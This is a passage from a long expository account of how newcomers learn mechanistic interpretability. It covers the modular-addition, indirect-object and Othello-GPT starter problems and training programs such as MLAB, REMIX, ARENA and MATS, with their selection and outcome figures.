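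In 2022 Nanda hoped that researchers would reverse-engineer models as fully as possible. By 2025 he considered complete reverse engineering basically doomed and favoured partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems. Sparse autoencoders are now among the essential techniques, but beginners only need to know how to use them, not how to train them.

The new guide will also become outdated. Nanda dated it 2 September 2025 and expected the section on learning with language models to go out of date fast. His first choice for that purpose was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with newer models. The three stages depend much less on any particular model or technique, so they will probably stay useful longer.

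Neither guide fully replaced a supervisor. Nanda wrote in 2022 that good research is especially hard to learn without a mentor, and in 2025 he told readers to make finding one a major priority. When he began supervising people, he was surprised by how much a weekly meeting helped, partly because a mentor can tell a beginner to drop an unpromising project.

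## Three starter problems: modular addition, indirect objects and Othello

Many newcomers practised on solved problems before attempting open ones. Guides and courses such as ARENA favoured three results from late 2022 and early 2023 on how a tiny transformer adds numbers, how GPT-2 chooses between two names, and how a model trained on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. All three came with public code, and later work has complicated each explanation.

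### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Each prompt had the form "a b =", and the model chose among 113 answers. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible prompts, so the researchers could train the model on 30 per cent of them and test it on the rest.

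The network soon got every training prompt right but did badly on the test prompts, because it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Nanda and his co-workers then read the finished algorithm out of the weights. It treats numbers as angles. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network goes through three steps:

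1. The embedding turns each input into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa) for a and (cos wb, sin wb) for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and add these values to get the point for a + b, as in two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare that point with the point for each possible answer c:

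cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, which the weights can store. The result is 1, a cosine's maximum, only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true for exactly one answer. The network needs no extra step to wrap around, since adding 113 to a number moves its point through k full circles, back to where it started.

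The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results to get the logit of c. A smaller case shows why one frequency is not enough. Let the modulus be 7, with a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
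| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score high on one frequency tend to score low on the other. With a modulus of 113, the lead on any single frequency is much smaller, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network the researchers studied most closely used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

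The best evidence for this account comes from ablations, experiments that remove part of a model to see how its performance changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the network's other computations were slightly harmful. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

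Once they knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the same network. They measured how well each snapshot did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training prompts without them. Training fell into three phases:

- Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400). The network learns the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). The trigonometric circuit gradually takes over on the training prompts, while the loss on the test prompts hardly moves.
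- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The network loses its memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps.

The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. The trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok, and networks with plenty of training data learned to generalise without the delay. Barez and colleagues describe a later theory of grokking as a competition between the two circuits. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

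The sudden jump in accuracy therefore hid a gradual change, which is why the result interested people who worry about abilities that appear without warning in larger models. But the researchers needed the finished circuit to know which frequencies to track, and they did not yet have a general way to predict when a jump would come.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add in a different way. They named the algorithm above the Clock and trained similar networks to add modulo 59. When they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs the same weight, the networks used an algorithm they called the Pizza. The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs.

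An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4, a little closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. In general, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line, or thin pizza slice, the midpoint falls in. The score for answer c becomes

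|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs together. But on any one circle, the Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which gives no direction, so the extra factor in the formula is zero. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's logits, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

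Networks with ordinary attention seemed to learn the Clock algorithm. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

Even the contrast between Clock and Pizza is now in doubt. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons in the two example networks from the 2023 paper. For each frequency, the inputs formed the same flat disc in both networks, as expected from the Pizza. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to numbers at roughly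 regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and combining several frequencies leaves one candidate. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number's remainders are enough to identify it.

None of this overturns the best-supported part of the original result, that the network places numbers on circles and adds up scores from a few frequencies. The dispute is over the step in between, where the network combines the two inputs to do the addition.

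### Indirect objects

The second exercise uses GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text and not built for the exercise. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, tried to explain how it completes a sentence with the right name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object, while John is the subject. A simple procedure solves it: find all the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

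GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers developed a more selective form of activation patching called path patching. It replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as directly from that head to the logits, without changing the other heads' outputs. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names in place of the originals. The researchers started at the logits, found the heads that affected them directly, then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on back through the model.

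They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. On the example sentence, the classes work as follows:

1. Previous token heads act at "went". They copy information about the token before it, the first "John".
2. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal where it was.
3. Induction heads, the kind that Elhage and colleagues had found in two-layer models, also act at the second "John". They attend to "went" because it followed "John" earlier, and so supply the same signal by another route.
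4. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
5. Three name mover heads also act at "to". With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.
6. Two negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of "Mary". The researchers guessed that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
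7. Eight backup name mover heads do little of this until someone disables the regular name movers, and then they take over.

Some of these findings were unexpected. Induction heads usually predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but here they act as pointers. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. The biggest surprise was that backup heads compensated when the researchers disabled all three name movers at once. The researchers had expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

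That result also showed how easily a circuit can look finished when it isn't, so Wang and colleagues set three tests for it.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit can do the task by itself. The researchers kept the 26 heads at the positions where they act and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Setting the outputs to zero instead gave noisy results, an early sign that such scores depend on the method.

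**Completeness** asks whether anything is missing. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score while missing half the mechanism. The remedy is to remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and to compare what remains:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

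where F is the average logit difference. If the model has a spare part that the circuit lacks, it will keep working after the circuit fails. There are about 67 million possible sets of 26 heads, far too many to test, so the researchers tried a sample. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes. But when they built up sets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this version of the test. The sets that broke it mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say why they mattered.

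**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this one as well would change the result. Every head changed it by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and the researchers could choose the most favourable set for each head.

The researchers also tried a cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation. The completeness test with random sets showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, although the targeted search found equally bad gaps in both circuits.

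Wang and colleagues then reasoned from the circuit that if the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause more errors. They wrote passages in which John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day (in a separate sentence), and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not explain the increase. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it is still a reasonable check on their explanation.

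The largest gap in the explanation is that it leaves out the MLPs. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads, with the MLPs' contribution taken as given. The researchers also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that affect the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

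### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so working out the board from a list of moves requires keeping track of the colour changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can move had its own token. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with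 C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal just 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model represents the board internally or relies on surface patterns in the lists of moves. They trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, got it down to 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not as simple directions in activation space.

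This was a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which largely assumes that features are directions, but the cause turned out to be the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). The error rate fell to 0.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for black and white in their own tests.

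The two ways of labelling a disc are related like this:

| | Black's turn | White's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | yours |
| White disc | yours | mine |

It is easy to show why a linear probe struggles to get from one to the other. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, αm + βt + γ, and answer "black" when it is positive. For the two black cases, it needs

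α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0

and adding these gives γ > 0. For the two white cases, it needs

α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0

and adding these gives γ < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, which is why it succeeded. The linear probe could still tell discs from empty squares, so it did better than guessing.

With hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for this model. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents the board relative to the current player needs to learn them only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

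Both teams also ran an intervention test to check whether the model uses this information. They took a game in progress, changed the activations as if one disc had the other colour, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They took as many top predictions as there were legal moves, then counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Li and colleagues found an average of 2.68 errors per case without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach (2.59 errors before, 0.06 after), which the model could not have seen in training.

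Their method adjusted the activations in many small steps, guided by the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues simply added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, a form of steering. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. This would not have worked so well if the directions had been an artifact of the probe.

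So the model represents the board and uses it. It appears to compute the board, and then the legal moves, with many local rules that each cover a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one short rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work, a neuron that roughly computes "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". A rule like this will often be right, but it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

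To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a short decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. The trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The researchers then disabled the neurons that the trees linked to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's logit fell by an average of 1.85 where that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.68 where a different pattern did. This suggests that the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, with some overlap between patterns.

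The model also has shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer, before it has computed the full board. This may be because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a rough check is enough. But changing the board representation still changed the predictions for these late moves, so the model seems to use both methods.

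People still disagree about whether these results show a "world model". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes them as evidence that language models learn the structure of a system rather than merely memorising patterns. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, are more cautious. They cite work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which treats the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. The version trained on random games holds up much better, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58. The 0.01 per cent error rate is far lower because it counts only the model's top choice.

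### What the exercises taught well and badly

All three problems use models small enough to run in a free online notebook. The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights, Othello-GPT has 25 million and GPT-2 small has 124 million. The answers are also easy to check. A learner can run the addition network on every possible prompt, and a few lines of code will give the true Othello board after any move. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task for similar reasons. The right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a published circuit to compare with.

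Learners can also use a known answer to check whether their methods work. Someone whose linear probe gets a quarter of the Othello squares wrong knows the fault is in the probe, the labels or the code, because a better result is possible. If the problem were still open, the same error rate could mean that the model doesn't represent the board at all. Students could also build on the results once they had reproduced them. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago report, Baldwin (2024) recreated the probes and interventions, then ran new experiments. In *Othello-GPT*, Tapken (2024) presented the work to a seminar on mechanistic interpretability at Heidelberg, noting that he leaned towards the view that language models simply use heuristics.

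Problems with well-known answers have become less useful as tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 listing the main classes of heads in the IOI circuit, apparently from memory, since it credits the work to Anthropic. A student with a language model as a tutor can now get the solution without running an experiment, and an AI agent that seems to discover the circuit may only be recalling it.

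The exercises have more serious weaknesses as preparation for work on large models. One is that they give little practice with superposition. The addition network had 512 neurons for five frequencies, and most of them handled only one. The IOI exercise avoids much of the difficulty by leaving out the MLPs, and it covers only sentences from a few templates. A learner could easily conclude that attention heads do most of the interesting computation.

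How quickly students can repeat this work also misleads them about the effort involved. Nanda, Chan and colleagues warned that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. Larger models use more and bigger circuits to do much harder things. A student can repeat the original analysis in a few days because somebody else has already found the right frequencies, but doesn't see how long that search took or how many dead ends it had.

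Perhaps the worst lesson these problems teach is that a model will always contain a neat algorithm to find. All three tasks have a short solution that a person could write down in advance, so the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody can write down such a solution for most of what a large model does, such as judging whether an argument is convincing. Even in Othello, whose rules are fully known, the first team chose labels that made sense to people and drew the wrong conclusion about the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg called this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Students who reproduce their result start with the right labels, so they get no practice at finding them.

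## Training programs that brought people in

Training programs gave newcomers the supervision that guides and starter problems could not. By 2025 the usual route into research was selection, a taught course, a project with a mentor, a publication and then a job. Most programs covered only part of this route. ARENA mainly taught, MATS mainly supplied mentors, and people often went from one to the other. When ARENA advertised its course for early 2026, it listed MATS first among the places its alumni had gone.

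### Redwood's bootcamp and REMIX

Redwood Research ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which later courses copied. About 40 people came to Berkeley in December 2021 for three weeks of intensive programming. Buck Shlegeris took the idea from a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19, where he noticed that beginners often get stuck on small technical problems but can keep programming for most of the day if someone nearby can help. He and Greenblatt, who both worked on MLAB, recall it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026).

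Shlegeris says about 70 per cent of the motivation for the bootcamp was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety find jobs and do them better. The rest was to interest people who were unlikely to join the field otherwise. One participant, a young quantitative trader, said he probably wouldn't give up his salary, but he now does safety work at an AI company. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of the participants went into AI safety, and accepts that many would have done so without the bootcamp.

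In the winter of 2022 to 2023, Redwood then ran a more ambitious program, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), whose participants were supposed to produce new research after only a week of training. According to its call for applications, Redwood planned to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month and to pay for their time, housing and travel. Applicants needed to know Python and linear algebra but didn't need experience of interpretability. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in any science, including economics and biology. It selected applicants through programming tests and an interview.

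In the first week, participants were to learn Redwood's software on Monday, reproduce findings about induction heads on Tuesday and test them on Wednesday. On Thursday they would study a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and on Friday they would reproduce part of the work on indirect objects. Small groups would then look for explanations of other behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small.

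Redwood thought it could supervise so many beginners because it had just developed a common test for their explanations, called causal scrubbing. Any explanation of a model implies that some activations are interchangeable. If an attention head passes on only the previous token, its output from one text should work equally well in another text with the same previous token. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation allows and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. A large drop shows that the explanation has left something out, but the test can't prove an explanation right.

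Shlegeris published his doubts in the call for applications. He wrote that Redwood had chosen behaviours that looked easy to explain, a practice he called "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching where the light is best. When Redwood studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects. He suspected that most of what language models do is more like this than like the tidy circuit for indirect objects.

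These doubts grew while REMIX was running. Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to several explanations from earlier research, and the scores were unimpressive. During a week-long break in the program, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability was worth the effort. Ryan Greenblatt recalls that he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Redwood moved on to other problems in 2023, and both now think it probably should not have worked on interpretability at all.

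Redwood trained people in a style of research that it was about to give up, although it had told them about the main reason beforehand. One of its teaching documents, *An introduction to language model interpretability*, advised REMIX participants on what to consider before running experiments and later appeared on LessWrong for newcomers in general.

### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, took much of its material from MLAB and from a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reviewed the second course, ARENA 2.0, describe six weeks in May and June 2023 with four taught chapters:

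- Prerequisites (5 days): how neural networks work and how to train them.
- Transformers and mechanistic interpretability (8 days): building a transformer from scratch, then working through a selection of research, much of it with Nanda's free material.
- Reinforcement learning (7 days): training a model by rewarding good behaviour, including the use of human ratings to train chatbots.
- Training at scale (4 days): spreading the work over many processors.

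Participants spent most of their time on programming exercises, often in pairs, with support from teaching assistants. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted participants to be able to use the techniques, not just recognise them. The interpretability chapter was the most popular, with median scores of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. The last two chapters scored 5 and 6 for structure. The organisers had tested that material less, and some participants complained that ready-made software hid the details they had come to learn.

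The course ended with a capstone project that participants chose themselves. One group investigated why a network trained to solve mazes pursued the wrong goal, and another tried to find a direction for truthfulness in GPT-2 XL. A capstone could also start a research career. Joseph Bloom's capstone became *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a study of a small transformer that plays simple games. By ARENA 2.0, he was advising most of the participants on their own projects.

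Sixteen participants answered the main career questions when they left. Fifteen agreed that they had made more valuable connections in the field, and 12 felt more confident that they were suited to it. OpenAI soon hired one participant to test models for dangerous capabilities, and another reached the last round of interviews at DeepMind. A common change in participants' plans was a greater interest in AI governance, which surprised the organisers because they were trying to train engineers. The organisers also worried about the cost of the course and whether there were enough jobs for its graduates.

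ARENA has since grown much more competitive. These are the figures ARENA and its later report give for the four most recent courses:

| Course | Dates | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | Spring 2025 | about 330 | – |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 |

Applications to ARENA roughly doubled between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but the number of places hardly changed, so the ratio of participants to applications fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 22. For the summer course, ARENA used a form, a coding test and an interview to look for programming skill and a likely career in AI safety rather than general AI development. Twelve of the 26 who finished had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight already had experience in AI safety. ARENA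 says it is not a true entry-level program.

Interpretability now takes up one week, a quarter of the teaching, compared with a third in 2023. The other weeks cover fundamentals (optional), reinforcement learning and testing language models. Participants still build a transformer and study induction heads, indirect object identification and superposition, and they now also cover sparse autoencoders and newer methods. The interpretability week was again the favourite, but some participants said they got only about halfway through the material.

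It is hard to tell from ARENA's data how much people learn. Participants in the summer of 2026 rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.3 after it. They guessed they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the same material alone, so the course saved them perhaps a week and a half. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a measure of learning that didn't depend on people's own opinions, but ARENA still relies mostly on surveys. One participant thought speed was irrelevant and the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

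The job figures also include people who already had a job offer when they arrived and used the course to prepare for it. Six of the 26 had a full-time AI safety job lined up at the end of the summer course, but all six had secured it before the course began. Eight people had offers at the end of ARENA 5.0, and ARENA notes that most of them had also arrived with one.

On the last day of ARENA's two 2026 courses, three of 55 participants were in a hiring process that had come about through ARENA. ARENA calls the two from the summer course "counterfactual placements", which is premature because they had not yet been hired. But the last day of a five-week course is too early to judge anyone's career. Most of the other participants were applying for jobs or planning to, and some alumni of earlier courses now work at Apollo Research, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and the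 UK's AI Security Institute.

### MATS

Participants in MATS, called scholars, mainly work on a research project under an experienced mentor. The program selects mentors first, considering how much their research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, what trusted experts think of them, and how they would otherwise spend their time. Each mentor then chooses scholars. MATS estimated in early 2024 that only about 500 people worked on technical AI safety, so the choice of mentors for a cohort of about 60 scholars could noticeably change what the field worked on.

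MATS received 429 applications for its fifth program, in the winter of 2023 to 2024, and accepted 63 people, or 15 per cent. Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. MATS reports working with 20 mentors, although it lists 23 by name. It could not afford as many scholars as the mentors wanted, so it gave places to the mentors who seemed likely to make the best use of them. This meant that an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a new mentor got any.

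Mentors usually set their own demanding questions and tasks for applicants. MATS also paid for a general programming test, but could afford it for only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants. Of those admitted, 40 per cent had a perfect score, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Programming skill clearly helped, but mentors rejected some people with perfect scores and accepted others with much lower ones.

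The main phase of MATS takes place in Berkeley and lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2023. Scholars write a research plan, carry it out and present the results to other researchers. MATS provides housing, an office and money for computing, and a separate charity offered stipends. After the summer program, the stipend fell from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which let MATS take about 18 more people. MATS based the cut on a survey in which past scholars said they would have come for $2,160 a month on average. MATS notes that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because of the money.

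Many scholars then apply for an extension in London or Berkeley, which lets them finish a project and publish it. The extension after the winter program had 36 scholars, up from 26 the time before. MATS found that 75 per cent of them published something, such as a paper, a forum post or code, and that conferences accepted 57 per cent of those results, which suggests that around four in ten scholars had conference papers. About five months after the program, 61 per cent of the group were working full-time on AI safety. But they had passed two rounds of selection, first for MATS and then for the extension, so they would probably have done better than average in any case.

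The program also takes up mentors' time, and 95 per cent of them said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects. In return they get help with their research, practice at supervising and sometimes a future colleague. They thought that 77 per cent of the scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a leading conference within a year, and that 41 per cent could get a job on an AI company's safety team. These figures are forecasts of what scholars could do, made by the mentors who chose them, so they are a poor substitute for counting papers and jobs.

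### Nanda's scholars

Newcomers could go from an application to a paper in Neel Nanda's group. To apply, they did a short research task, investigating a small question about a model and writing up what they found. This let Nanda judge the skills he cared about, such as choosing a sensible experiment or noticing that a result is too good to be true, which a programming test measures poorly.

Those who passed went on to a trial phase. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, this was a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint, which helped decide who could stay for the main program. Only Nanda's scholars had such a phase that winter. Those who stayed then worked with him on a paper, which they could finish within months of applying. The three stages of his 2025 guide for beginners follow the same order.

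The drawback of hard application tasks is that most of the effort goes into applications that fail. MATS acknowledges that these tasks put off some promising people, but says past applicants often found them fun and useful. Unlike a programming test, a research task at least leaves a rejected applicant with a small finished project.

By late 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, a large number for a field he had estimated that summer at a couple of hundred, even if some of the 50 later left it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had become pessimistic about the same research but found his approach sensible. They describe him as looking for projects that are likely to show something good and getting his scholars to do them. Redwood had wanted complete explanations of behaviours that might not have any, which is much harder for someone with a month to spend. Beginners need projects that can succeed,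 but choosing projects this way may make the field look more successful than it is.

### What became of MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021 to the summer of 2023. It got 72 responses, or 46 per cent of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or control (limiting the harm if they don't), and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups to report that 78 per cent were working on alignment.

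Alumni who have done well or stayed in touch with the community are more likely to answer a survey like this, so the true share working on alignment is probably below the reported 78 per cent. The response rate implies about 156 eligible alumni, of whom about 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents did and 90 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

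"Working on alignment" also covers very different situations. Some independent researchers had grants and a clear plan, but one respondent found living on short-term grants too stressful and had been applying for safety jobs for years. Fifty-four per cent of all respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer.

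Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. For 78 per cent, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This total combines the two answers, and "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made a difference.

Among alumni, 82 per cent called the other scholars a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Most of the comments were warm, but a few alumni had complaints. One person's relationship with a doctoral supervisor had suffered slightly, another thought a job in machine learning would have been better engineering practice, and a third left feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

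### Smaller programs

Several other programs also offered mentored projects. SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can take part without leaving a job or a degree. PIBBSS recruits researchers from other disciplines, such as biology and the social sciences, to bring their ideas to AI safety. Pivotal supports work on AI policy as well as technical research. Anthropic, an AI company, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays fellows to do safety research with the company's staff as mentors.

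LASR Labs is more like MATS in that participants do full-time research, though they work in the same London office as ARENA. In its call for applications for summer 2026, it says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. The publication record is impressive for beginners. The employment figure comes from an advertisement that doesn't give the number of alumni, so it is hard to compare with the MATS survey.

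### Rejected applicants and the missing comparison

Far more people apply to these programs than get in. MATS turned down about 85 per cent of applicants in the winter of 2023 to 2024, partly because it would rather reject a strong applicant than waste a mentor's time on a weak one. It describes those who only just missed out as "generally quite talented". Some people who miss one round join a later one, including four ARENA participants in early 2026 who had impressed the organisers in an earlier round but had been unable to attend. It is not known what happened to most of the other applicants who missed out.

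Nobody can tell how much a program achieved without knowing what its participants would have done otherwise, and none of the programs has measured this. MATS came closest when it asked scholars at the start of its winter 2023–24 program how they would probably have spent the season otherwise. More than a third thought they would have done alignment research anyway, 24 per cent without a mentor and 13 per cent with one. Another 21 per cent expected they would have been at a technology company doing something unrelated to alignment, and the program may have changed more for them. These answers are guesses from people who had just decided to attend.

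A better method would be to follow applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so any later difference would mostly be due to the program. Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second work in AI safety two years later. The program would have raised the share by 15 percentage points, much less than the 60 per cent that a survey of its alumni would show.

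One cohort would be too small for this comparison. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 points, so an apparent effect of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the margin would be about 10 points, but reaching that number would take several years of applications or an agreement between programs to share their data. Sharing data would also help because someone rejected by MATS may well get into LASR Labs or Pivotal. A researcher who didn't know which applicants had done so would be comparing MATS with a mixture of other programs and no program, and would underestimate the effect of training.

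## Free software and public models made for interpretability research

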